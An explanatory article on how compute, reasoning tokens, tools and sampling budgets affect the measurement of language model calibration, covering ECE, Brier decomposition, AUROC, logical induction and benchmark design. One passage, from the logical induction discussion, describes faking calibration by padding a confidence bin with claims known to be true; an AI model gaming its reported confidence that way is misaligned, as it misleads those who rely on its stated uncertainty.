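# Fixing compute and tool budgets when scoring language model calibration

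## What a calibration score measures and what a budget includes

A language model can state how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely these stated confidences match how often the answers are right. In a well-calibrated model, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure calibration on questions that fact or proof has already settled, whether or not the model knows the answer. The score depends on the model and on its budget, which covers everything the model may use before it answers: reasoning tokens (the words and pieces of words it generates while working on the problem), tools such as a search engine, repeated attempts, and time.

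There are 106 prime numbers between 10,000 and 11,000. A model that has to give this count at once can do little better than a rule of thumb for how common primes are at that size, which gives about 108. With room to reason at length, it can test each candidate, but this takes a few thousand divisions and it could make a mistake in any of them. With a code interpreter, it can count the primes with a few lines of code. If, to use invented figures, the model is right on questions of this kind 5% of the time in the first setting, 60% in the second and 99% in the third, then its calibrated confidence on the same question is 5%, 60% or 99%, depending on the setting. The settings differ in the model's information state, which is what it has seen and worked out when it gives its confidence.

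### Scoring ten answers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as a condition on probabilities:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If a model is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives with 0.8 confidence should be right. A finite test may include only a few answers at any one confidence level, so testers can't check this exactly. Instead, they group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the fraction of its answers that are right. The ten invented answers below are sorted this way.

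| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| All (mean 0.66) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | +0.06 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

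ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The table gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14, where zero is the best possible value.

The formula drops the sign of each gap, so an ECE of 0.14 could come from an overconfident or an underconfident model. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) therefore report overconfidence separately in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, as mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test. For the ten answers, this overconfidence gap is 0.66 − 0.60 = +0.06. It is smaller than the ECE because accuracy on the two answers at 0.3 was higher than their stated confidence, which offsets part of the excess confidence in the other rows.

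The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome cᵢ, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

A right answer at 0.9 adds a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong answer at 0.9 adds 0.81. The squared errors for the ten answers sum to 2.46, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.246. Lower is better. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) notes that a perfectly calibrated model can still score above zero. A score of zero requires a confidence of 1 in every right answer and 0 in every wrong one.

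Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The table's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 of them and ties in 8, so AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625. Random confidences would score about 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it at 0.625, while ECE nearly doubles, to 0.27.

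Now suppose the model states 0.6, its average accuracy, for every answer. All ten answers fall into one bin in which confidence and accuracy agree exactly, so ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, warn that such a model looks well calibrated even though its confidences give no information about which answers are likely to be wrong. The last row below shows a more useful way to reach zero ECE, in which the model keeps the original groups but states each group's actual accuracy.

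| Stated confidence | ECE | Overconfidence gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, as above | 0.14 | +0.06 | 0.246 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 0.75, 0.5 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |

Even the Brier score is slightly better for the constant 0.6 than for the original numbers, although Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that it reflects discrimination as well as calibration. When all answers in a group share one confidence and overall accuracy is a, the Brier score is a(1 − a), plus the weighted mean of the squared calibration gaps, minus the weighted mean of the squared distances between each group's accuracy and a. For the original numbers, that is 0.240 + 0.021 − 0.015. Miscalibration raised the score by more than separating better answers from worse ones lowered it. The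 first term depends on accuracy alone, so a bigger budget that makes a model more accurate can change its Brier score without changing its calibration.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all ten answers into a single bin lowers it from 0.14 to 0.06, because overconfidence and underconfidence then cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes both this problem and sampling error, which is severe in small bins. Four answers can have an accuracy of 0.75 or 1 but not 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap in the top row of the first table. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1, while *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper on the SimpleQA set of short factual questions, uses 15.

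### Where the confidence comes from

In the ten answers, the confidence is a number that the model writes out. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write a figure such as 61% or a word such as "medium" after each answer. Testers now mostly just ask for the confidence in the prompt. This works with any model that produces text, including one that has looked things up first, but its weakness is that the values are coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values over a whole test set, and more than half of its confidences were exactly 95%. With so few values, a large share of the pairs compared to compute an AUROC can be ties.

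A second source is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. A language model generates text by giving every possible next token a probability, so getting this number requires no extra computation. But the number depends on the wording, and if a claim has twenty natural phrasings, each may have a low probability even when the model is nearly sure of the claim, as Lin and colleagues explain. They also tried a variant that avoids this problem by taking the probability of the word "True" after the finished answer. Outside testers often cannot use either version, because many companies do not release token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues list the interfaces to OpenAI's models and to Anthropic's Claude among those that return none.

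The remaining method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence. If five attempts at the prime question give 106, 106, 104, 106 and 107, the confidence in 106 is 3/5. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, since two samples can express the same answer in different words. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) draws 50 samples per question and uses another model to group them. The SimpleQA paper uses 100 samples per question.

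Measuring confidence by agreement among samples uses compute, and with reasoning models it uses a lot. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that every further sample is another complete run of reasoning. For a classification task, Merdjanovska and colleagues put the compute at 1.0 times that of the bare answer with token probabilities, 1.7 times with a stated confidence and 4.0 times with agreement among four samples. If the tester also grades the most common answer rather than the first one, sampling changes the accuracy as well as the confidence. So the budgets are unequal when one model's stated confidence is compared with another model's agreement over 50 samples, even if every run has the same token cap.

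### The parts of a budget

The simplest part of a budget is a cap on tokens. OpenAI's API has one that covers reasoning and visible output together. A run that hits the cap stops, sometimes before it produces a visible answer, which leaves no answer or confidence to score. The tester has to decide whether to count such runs as wrong or drop them from the test. Dropping them probably raises the measured accuracy, since long runs tend to come from hard questions.

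Commercial models also have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Lower effort shortens the reasoning and leads to fewer, terser tool calls. The default level varies by model, with Claude Opus 5 set to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium. The amount of thinking at a given level also differs between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI has a separate "pro" mode that adds model work at whatever effort level the user has chosen. Reporting the effort level is therefore useful, but it does not fix the amount of compute.

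Budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*, gives tighter control over reasoning models, which mark the end of their thinking with a special token and then write the answer. To shorten the thinking, the tester inserts that token once the reasoning reaches the limit, and the model gives the best answer it has. To extend it, the tester suppresses the token when the model would otherwise stop and adds the word "Wait", after which the model continues and may recheck its work. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) distinguishes between adding "Wait" a fixed number of times and adding it until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens. A tester can also end the reasoning at many points and record the answer and confidence at each, as Yoon and colleagues do. These methods require control over the text during generation. OpenAI's interface hides the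 reasoning tokens, so outside testers cannot force budgets this way on its models.

A budget needs to specify more about code execution and retrieval than whether the model has them. For code, it should include which libraries the model can load, how long a program may run and whether it can reach the internet, because a program with internet access is also a search tool. Retrieval means fetching documents for the model to read before it answers, and a model without it, or any other outside source, works closed-book. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give their models a search tool that returns titles, snippets and addresses, and a browser that returns the full text of a page. The budget also includes the collection of documents behind the tools. The live web changes between tests and may contain the test questions with their answers,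 while a fixed collection avoids changes between tests but may lack a document that would help.

A budget can also limit the number of tool calls or actions. Liu and colleagues set a separate cap on calls for each tool. *R³-Bench* (2026) instead counts the actions a model executes, regardless of the number of turns, so a turn with three counted commands uses three units. A budget should also include time and, for the reason given above, the number of samples per question. Docker's *Budget*, a setting in a tool for running AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps), can cap time, money and tokens. But a time limit ties the score to hardware, because a model can do less reasoning in ten minutes on a slow server.

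### Limits, actual use and what the model can see

A model may use far less than its cap allows, so Liu and colleagues distinguish the budget (the cap) from the cost (what the model actually uses). They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro as a search agent in a standard loop of reasoning and tool calls. It made about 8 searches per question with a cap of 10 calls per tool, about 14 with a cap of 30, and still about 14 with a cap of 100. A calibration score labelled "up to 100 searches" would therefore describe a model that typically made about 14. Actual use is easy to report when the API returns it, and OpenAI's API returns the exact number of reasoning tokens with every response.

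Limits differ in whether the model is told about them. Budget forcing cuts the model off without warning. *R³-Bench*, in its tests without tools, enforces a token limit and also states it in the prompt. Anthropic's *Task budgets* show the model a running countdown of its remaining tokens but let it overrun, and a separate parameter enforces the hard limit. (The smallest task budget is 20,000 tokens, probably more than most short factual questions need.) Liu and colleagues ran the same agent under the same caps with and without a display of the remaining calls, which in effect tested two different budgets. Showing the limit could considerably change the model's stated confidence, because a model that can track its remaining budget has a chance to wrap up its work or lower its confidence, while one cut off without warning has to state its confidence in a half-finished calculation.

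Two token limits of the same size can also count different tokens. In an example from Anthropic, Claude checks a code repository for security problems. It generates 15,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and report, and reads 4,000 tokens of tool results. Anthropic counts both, for a total of 19,000. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts only the tokens the model generates, so the same run would total 15,000. An enforced cap of 16,000 tokens would stop the run under the first rule and let it finish under the second.

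## The view that calibration holds only relative to a budget

A settled question already has one right answer, so on one view a model's 70% confidence means that about 70% of the answers it gives with that confidence, after a fixed amount of computing and reading, are right. On this view, a confidence is calibrated or miscalibrated only for a particular budget, and a calibration score reported without the budget is incomplete, like a boiling point reported without a pressure.

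### Probabilities that change without new evidence

The British statistician I. J. Good worked this idea out for mathematics. In *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), he gave a probability of 0.1 to the claim that the millionth digit of pi is 7. The digit is fixed, and a short computer calculation shows that it is 1. But someone who has to bet before calculating has no reason to prefer one digit to another, so 0.1 is a sensible probability. After the calculation, their probability falls to 0, although they have no new evidence about the world. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through reasoning alone.

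Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this, because it gives logically equivalent statements the same probability. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction* that a true claim about a digit of pi is a theorem of arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that probabilities that obey all the usual rules must also give 1 to the correct output of any program that finishes. Such probabilities describe a reasoner with unlimited time to think. By that standard, the only acceptable confidences on a settled mathematical question are 0 and 1, and a model without the time to work out the answer has no way to meet that standard.

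Good changed the axiom so that two statements must have the same probability only once the reasoner has seen that they are equivalent. Each probability then needs a time index, where Pₜ(E) is the probability of E after the reasoning done up to time t. The claim about the millionth digit can have P₀ = 0.1 before the calculation and P₁ = 0 after it without contradiction.

The time index does not allow a reasoner to change its mind in a direction it can foresee. Anyone who expects an hour's further work to raise their probability, on average, should raise it now. So the present probability equals the expected later one:

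P₀(E) = E₀[P₁(E)]

Someone who gives probability 0.1 to the digit being a 7 expects the calculation to move that probability to 1 with probability 0.1 and to 0 with probability 0.9, which averages 0.1. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, applies the same rule to a person about to consult an expert who is always right. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3 must also give 0.3 to the expert predicting rain. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a long-run version of the rule for an algorithm that reasons about mathematics.

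Reading and calculating both change a model's information state, but they remove different kinds of ignorance. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast a digit of pi with a coin toss that nobody in the room saw. Enough thinking can determine the digit but not the result of the toss. Most factual questions are like the toss for a closed-book model that never learned the answer. More reasoning tokens may help it recall or rule out candidates, but only retrieval can supply a date it doesn't have.

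### A thousand digits of pi

Suppose a tester asks a model to name 1,000 digits of pi, all so far out that it can't have memorised them. The model gets one of three budgets: no calculation at all, code that has time to compute half of the digits, or code that can compute all of them. It states a confidence of 1 for each digit it computes. For the others it guesses and states 0.1, and exactly one guess in ten is right. (In a real test the share would vary a little by luck.)

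For a given set of questions and a budget B, let Acc(B) be the share of correct answers, Conf(B) the mean stated confidence, and ECE(B) the expected calibration error. The overconfidence gap is Conf(B) − Acc(B).

| Budget B | Acc(B) | Conf(B) | ECE(B) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calculation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Code for half the digits | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Code for all the digits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

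Computed digits add no squared error. A guess given a probability of 0.1 adds 0.81 if it is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, so guesses add 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 on average.

The model is perfectly calibrated in every row. Its confidence rises tenfold from top to bottom because it has more information in the lower rows. If a tester paired the confidence from the top row with the answers from the bottom row, the gap would be 0.10 − 1.00 = −0.90, and the model would look severely underconfident even though it was calibrated in both rows. This can happen by accident when the tester asks for a confidence before the model does its work.

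Confidence ought to reflect the information state, but the notation refers to the budget because calibration compares confidence with a frequency, and measuring a frequency requires a group of similar cases. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates the difficulty with a man called Sam and his risk of dying within a year. The death rate among men of Sam's age is easy to measure. Matching on his smoking, diet and exercise as well makes the group more like Sam but smaller, and with enough detail only Sam is left. A model's information state, taken literally, includes every token of its reasoning and every page it has read, so hardly any two answers would share one. A budget is a coarser description that covers many information states, and ECE(B) pools them all.

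Pooling computed and guessed digits can hide large differences between them. In the middle row, the model could state 0.55 for all 1,000 digits and ECE(B) would still be zero. But the model has access to information about which of its programs returned a digit. A confidence of 0.55 in a digit it has just computed matches the average over the budget but ignores that information.

### Calibrated forecasters with different amounts of information

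Meteorologists met the same problem decades ago, because a forecaster who announces the local average chance of rain every day is calibrated and no help to anyone. Dawid mentions this case in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). The usual tool for separating calibration from knowledge is the split of the Brier score into three parts, which the American meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 and which the previous section applied to ten invented answers. In his terms:

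Brier = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is the a(1 − a) term, which depends only on how often the predicted event happens. Reliability measures calibration error, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is high when forecasts sort cases into groups with very different outcomes.

Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in forecast verification, note that a statistical correction can repair reliability after the fact but can't improve resolution. For example, it can relabel forecasts of 0.9 as 0.75 if that is how often they come true. In the pi example, relabelling would correct the confidence of a model that states 0.3 for its guesses, but it wouldn't find any digits.

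DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, define precisely when one calibrated forecaster knows more than another. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if adding random noise to A's forecasts can produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's. The least refined forecaster always states the event's average frequency, and the most refined states only 0 or 1 and is always right. For example, a model that has computed all of the 1,000 digits states 1 or 0 for the claim "this digit is 7" about each one. Replacing a random half of those values with 0.1 produces forecasts with the same statistical properties as those of a model that could compute only half the digits. Replacing the rest as well produces the forecasts of a model that computes none. Adding noise cannot reverse this process, because it cannot turn a forecast of 0.1 into knowledge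 of whether the digit is 7.

DeGroot explains that if forecaster A is more refined than forecaster B, anyone choosing between their forecasts should prefer A's, whatever the decision. But many pairs can't be ranked this way, and two budgets can easily produce such a pair. Suppose half the claims in a test are true. With code, a model proves 20% of the claims, refutes another 20% and stays at 0.5 on the rest. With search, it finds mildly useful evidence about every claim and states 0.8 for half of them and 0.2 for the other half. Both sets of confidences are calibrated. A person who has to bet on every claim at even odds would be right 70% of the time with code and 80% with search. A person who acts only when at least 95% sure could act on 40% of the claims with code and on none with search. Code has a slightly better Brier score (0.15, against 0.16 for search), but that ranking comes from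 the scoring formula and doesn't hold for the person betting at even odds.

The Brier score is one of the proper scores, which are scores that reward a forecaster, on average, for stating its actual probability. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), Bröcker shows that all of them allow a similar split and that better information improves the resolution term. So for budgets that do form a ladder, with each giving the model everything that the one below it gives and more, proper scores reward the higher rungs. Calibration doesn't. It is equally available at the bottom, to a model that does no work, and can't by itself justify any choice of budget. (Good counted the cost of further analysis as a legitimate reason to stop.)

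### A fixed claim or the model's own answer

DeGroot and Fienberg compare forecasters who all predict the same event, rain, so its long-run frequency is the same for each of them. "This digit is 7" is also an event whose truth doesn't depend on the model. But a bigger budget can change the model's answer, and with it the event that "My answer is right" refers to. The table gives Murphy's terms for both kinds of event in the pi example, where reliability is zero throughout.

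| Event | Budget | Share true | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This digit is 7" | No calculation | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| "This digit is 7" | Code for half | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| "This digit is 7" | Code for all | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| "My answer is right" | No calculation | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| "My answer is right" | Code for half | 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.2025 | 0.045 |
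| "My answer is right" | Code for all | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier scores agree only because a guess is right as often as a digit is 7, and the other columns differ. For the fixed claim, uncertainty stays at 0.09 and resolution rises steadily as the model calculates more digits. For the model's own answers, resolution rises to 0.2025 and then falls to zero when every answer is right, because there are no wrong answers to separate out. Resolution is therefore zero both when the model guesses every digit and when it gets every digit right. AUROC has a similar problem, rising from 0.5 with no calculation to about 0.95 with code for half the digits, then becoming undefined with code for all of them.

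The constant confidence of 0.55 from the middle budget gives a Brier score of 0.2475, far worse than the 0.09 of the model that calculated nothing, although the model with code has 450 more right answers. The model with code scores worse because its accuracy is close to one half, where the uncertainty term is largest, and a constant confidence cannot offset that term.

The rule that later probabilities average to the present one also holds only for fixed claims. Suppose a model is asked for a digit. Before running any code, it guesses 3 and gives that guess a 0.1 chance of being right. After running the code, it gives its new answer a probability of 1. This rise is foreseeable, and there is nothing wrong with it, because the two probabilities are about different answers. Before it starts, the model can consistently state 0.1 for its guess and nearly 1 for the answer it will eventually give.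 A test of the rule would have to keep the claim fixed, for example by asking for the probability that the digit is 3 both before and after the code runs.

Most tests of language models score the confidence in the model's own answer, which suits the way people use it. This also detects some cases, missed when scoring fixed claims, where a model's confidence doesn't reflect what it has computed. A model could compute every digit and still state 0.1 for each claim that a digit is 7, and its ECE on those claims would be zero. If it stated 0.1 for its own computed answers, its ECE would be 0.9. However, scoring own answers means that the events no longer match across budgets. DeGroot and Fienberg's ranking requires a common event, so it doesn't apply to own answers without further work.

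### Calibration on every subset of questions

The model that states 0.55 for every digit passes a calibration test over all 1,000 digits but fails one restricted to the digits it has computed, where its accuracy is 100%. Requiring calibration on subsets as well would address this, but requiring it on enough subsets threatens the view that calibration is relative to a budget.

Dawid builds up the demand in stages, using weather forecasts. If it rains on every odd-numbered day and no others, a forecaster who always states 50% is calibrated overall but fails a test restricted to odd-numbered days. A stricter test can also use days selected by what the forecaster knew, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, traces the idea of choosing cases by a rule to Richard von Mises, who required a random sequence to keep its limiting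 frequency in every subsequence picked out by such a rule.

In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid proves that if two forecasters work from the same information and both stay calibrated on all the subsets that the information can define, their forecasts must converge. He treats the values they converge on as the objective probabilities for that information, and different information gives different objective probabilities.

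So far the result supports the relative view. It also provides a check, for fixed claims only, on a model that answers first closed-book and then with search. Among the claims the model gives 0.4 closed-book, search may raise some to 0.95 and lower others to 0.05, but if the model is calibrated both times in Dawid's strict sense, the new confidences average 0.4. If they average 0.6, at least one set of confidences is miscalibrated.

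The difficulty is deciding what the information can define. Dawid used computability theory to make this precise, so the tests may include any rule that a computer program could follow, however long the program takes to run. Because a program can compute pi, the tests can select every position where the digit is 7. The frequency of 7 is 100% on that subset and zero on the remaining positions, so a forecaster who always states 0.1 fails on both. Only forecasts that approach 0 or 1, whichever is correct each time, pass all such tests. For any settled question that a program could answer, the definition therefore ignores the budget, and a model that states 0.1 because it had no time to calculate is miscalibrated.

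Factual questions avoid this only while the answer is outside the information available to the tests. If the tests can use a library that the model was not allowed to use, they can select exactly the claims that the library confirms. The same thing happens when someone builds a test set from questions that a model has already got wrong. Any model would look overconfident on that set because the questions were selected by their outcomes.

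Dawid's position in *On Individual Risk* is milder than his theorem might suggest. He argues that even someone who believes complete information would make every event predictable can use probabilities between 0 and 1, so long as that information is out of reach. He also insists that a fair test may use only the forecaster's information. The objection from pi depends on counting everything that could be computed from that information as part of it. That is a strange way to describe a model that had the definition of pi but had to answer at once, without working out the positions of the 7s.

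It may also be unreasonable to demand that a forecasting rule pass every test, because no rule can guarantee in advance that it will be calibrated on all the subsets its information defines. Any rule would fail if the weather turned out dry whenever it gave a 50% or higher chance of rain and wet whenever it gave a lower one.

### Tests with limits of their own

The natural reply is to limit the tests as well as the forecaster. A confidence of 0.1 for distant digits of pi can then be calibrated against every test that also can't compute them. Two bodies of theory formalize this idea, one for reasoning about mathematics and the other for prediction in general.

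Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them daily while a slower process proves theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.3 is a price of 30 cents. The algorithm has to set prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far. If the algorithm kept pricing claims that a digit is 7 at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share in each new claim and come out ahead. The traders correspond to the subset tests, and the limit on their computing time is the budget.

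For digits of pi, this gives the answer Good wanted. Garrabrant and colleagues choose positions that grow too fast for any feasible calculation to reach. If no efficient rule can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the first probabilities the algorithm gives for "this digit is 7" converge to 10% along the sequence. Later, with enough time to compute a particular digit, the algorithm moves its probability for that digit to 0 or 1.

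"Logical Induction" also proves a calibration theorem. Suppose the algorithm gives a probability near 80% to infinitely many claims in a sequence. If the share of true claims among these approaches a limit, that limit is 80%. The theorem needs this condition, and the paper's example of why should worry anyone who scores calibration on a benchmark. Consider claims in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether one distant digit of pi is even. A reasoner who can't compute the digit should give each claim 50%. Suppose the first three clusters are false and the fourth is true. After 1,111 claims, 90% have been true. If the fifth cluster is false, the share after 11,111 claims is 9%. The measured calibration error is about 0.4 at both points, although 50% was the best available probability for every claim.

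Having many claims doesn't prevent this problem, because the 11,111 claims contain only five independent outcomes. Benchmark questions can cluster in the same way. If 300 of 1,000 questions draw on one web page and the page is wrong, a model with search may fail all 300, and a single bad source will look like gross overconfidence. Retrieval also makes the clusters depend on the budget, since a closed-book model never reads the page.

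Calibration is also easy to fake, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. A reasoner whose "80%" claims are true only 60% of the time can add an equal number of claims that it knows to be true and label them 80% as well. The combined group is then 80% true. Their stronger theorem rules this out when an efficient rule can separate the two kinds of claim. On any subset that an efficient rule can select, even one that uses the algorithm's past prices, the average gap between probability and truth tends to zero, provided that the frequency of true claims converges. If the frequency doesn't converge, as with the clusters, the gap still tends to zero on subsets where the algorithm can learn whether earlier claims were true before it prices the next one.

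These results all concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long it takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. The results show that a bounded reasoner can meet a demanding standard of calibration on settled questions. Experiments are needed to find out whether any language model comes close to that standard.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, obtain guarantees that don't depend on an infinite sequence. They start from a case much like pi. Half of all outcomes are certain to be 1 and half are certain to be 0, but no efficient observer can tell which are which any better than by tossing a coin. The best feasible prediction is then 1/2 for every case. To make this precise, they imagine a test A that receives a case i together with an outcome. The outcome is either the real one, o*, or a simulated one, õ, drawn at random with the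 predicted probability p̃(i). The predictor passes if A can hardly tell the difference:

|Pr[A(i, o*; p̃) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p̃) = 1]| ≤ ε

The condition must hold for every test in a chosen class. When the prediction is 0.1 for "this digit is 7", a test that only counts how often the outcome is "yes" gets 10% for both real and simulated outcomes, so it detects no difference. A test that computes the digit and accepts only correct outcomes will accept every real outcome, but it will accept a simulated one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The difference is 0.18, so the predictor fails for any smaller ε. The difference falls to 0.09 if the model has computed half the digits, and to zero if the test can compute only the digits that the model has computed.

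Whether such predictors exist, and how large they have to be, depends on what information the test can use. When the test uses only cases, outcomes and the matching predictions, Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor of modest size always exists. If the tests are circuits of size s, a circuit of size on the order of s/ε² is enough, however complicated the real process is. Passing these tests is closely equivalent to multi-calibration, which means calibration on every subgroup in a large collection. Tests that can also make new queries to the predictor are much harder to pass. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, sometimes no efficient predictor passes all the efficient tests of that kind.

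The same scheme covers new information, which lengthens the description of each case and so gives both the predictor and the tests more to use. A predictor that passed before may now fail and need updating. For example, confidence that was calibrated when a language model answered closed-book may fail once a search result is added, because the tests can then use the retrieved page too.

The relative view still holds despite the objection, but a claim of calibration must be qualified by the power of the tests as well as by the model's budget. Ordinary ECE is one of the weaker tests. It groups answers only by stated confidence, which is why a constant 0.55 can pass. Testers can make it considerably stronger with little extra work by using what the run recorded. They can compute the overconfidence gap separately for answers where the program finished and where it timed out, or where the search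 returned a relevant page and where it returned nothing. The model had this information when it stated its confidence, so a gap on one of these subsets is an error by the standard of its own budget. The only extra information the tester needs is the correct answers.

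## Equal limits for every model, or each system as people use it

If a calibration score applies only to the budget it was measured under, testers have to choose that budget. Some give every model the same access and limits, so that a difference between scores is more likely to come from the models. Others leave each system with the tools and settings it normally runs with, because those produce the answers people read. Many tests mix the two approaches. Few testers argue for their choice as a position on calibration. Most papers describe a set-up and report accuracy or a Brier score, so readers usually have to infer the tester's view from the design of the test.

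### The same access for every model

If one model can read web pages before stating its confidence and another has to rely on memory, a lower ECE for the first may reflect better self-knowledge or just better sources. A tester who wants to compare self-knowledge therefore has to give both models the same access, most simply by giving neither any tools.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, appears to test every model without tools. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* presents it as a test of whether models "know what they know". The paper doesn't explicitly ban tools, but it describes none, and its grading rules fit models without them. If a model replies that it can't answer without researching the web, the reply counts as "not attempted", not as wrong. To measure calibration, the prompt asks for a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%. OpenAI's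 larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions, but the models consistently overstated their confidence.

Models also differ in what their training data covers. Every SimpleQA question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, to be fair to models with training data up to that date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, requires that Wikipedia support every answer in its closed-book part, since a model has probably seen Wikipedia in training. Differences in training data matter more for accuracy than for calibration, since a model can be calibrated even about facts that were not in its training data.

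Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) explicitly rule out tools in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. They report that models with tools score close to 100% on it, so they recommend it only for testing stored knowledge. For calibration testing, tools would also leave too few wrong answers to measure discrimination. Without tools, the best model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, which leaves plenty of both right and wrong answers.

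Even this test equalises only part of the budget. Haas and colleagues set equal limits on information but tested reasoning as people use it, running every model with its standard API settings. Each model therefore reasoned as much as its developer's defaults allowed. Differences in reasoning probably matter less here than they would in mathematics, because by their count only 3.7% of the questions need any reasoning.

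A fair comparison also needs a common rule about declining to answer. In the same results, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 94.6% and got 53.8% right. A calibration score computed on attempted answers would cover very different sets of questions for the two models. SimpleQA's calibration prompt reduces this problem by asking for a best guess on every question.

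### Equal limits with tools

Some recent forecasting tests give models closely controlled tools. Their questions are still open on the date the model must forecast from, but the same protocols would work for settled questions.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives all 12 models the same caps of 120 rounds of tool use and 400 calls per forecast. The test uses 230 past events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the news, and models forecast each event from several fixed dates before the outcome. They can search an archive of 18.8 million news articles, but the search returns only articles dated on or before the forecast date. They can also read full articles and run Python programs of up to 10 seconds.

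In the test's runs without tools, Ye and colleagues doubled the output cap for nearly every model, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, because a model without tools has to produce its whole forecast in one call. The two conditions are still unequal, because with tools the cap applies to each call separately. If every iteration is one model call, a full run with tools could generate almost four million tokens. GPT-5.5's Brier score improved from 0.698 to 0.564 with tools (on a scale from 0 to 2, because it sums the errors over all possible outcomes). Some of that gain may come from extra room to reason or from code, but access to news probably accounts for much of it, since forecasts with tools improved as events unfolded while those without tools stayed flat.

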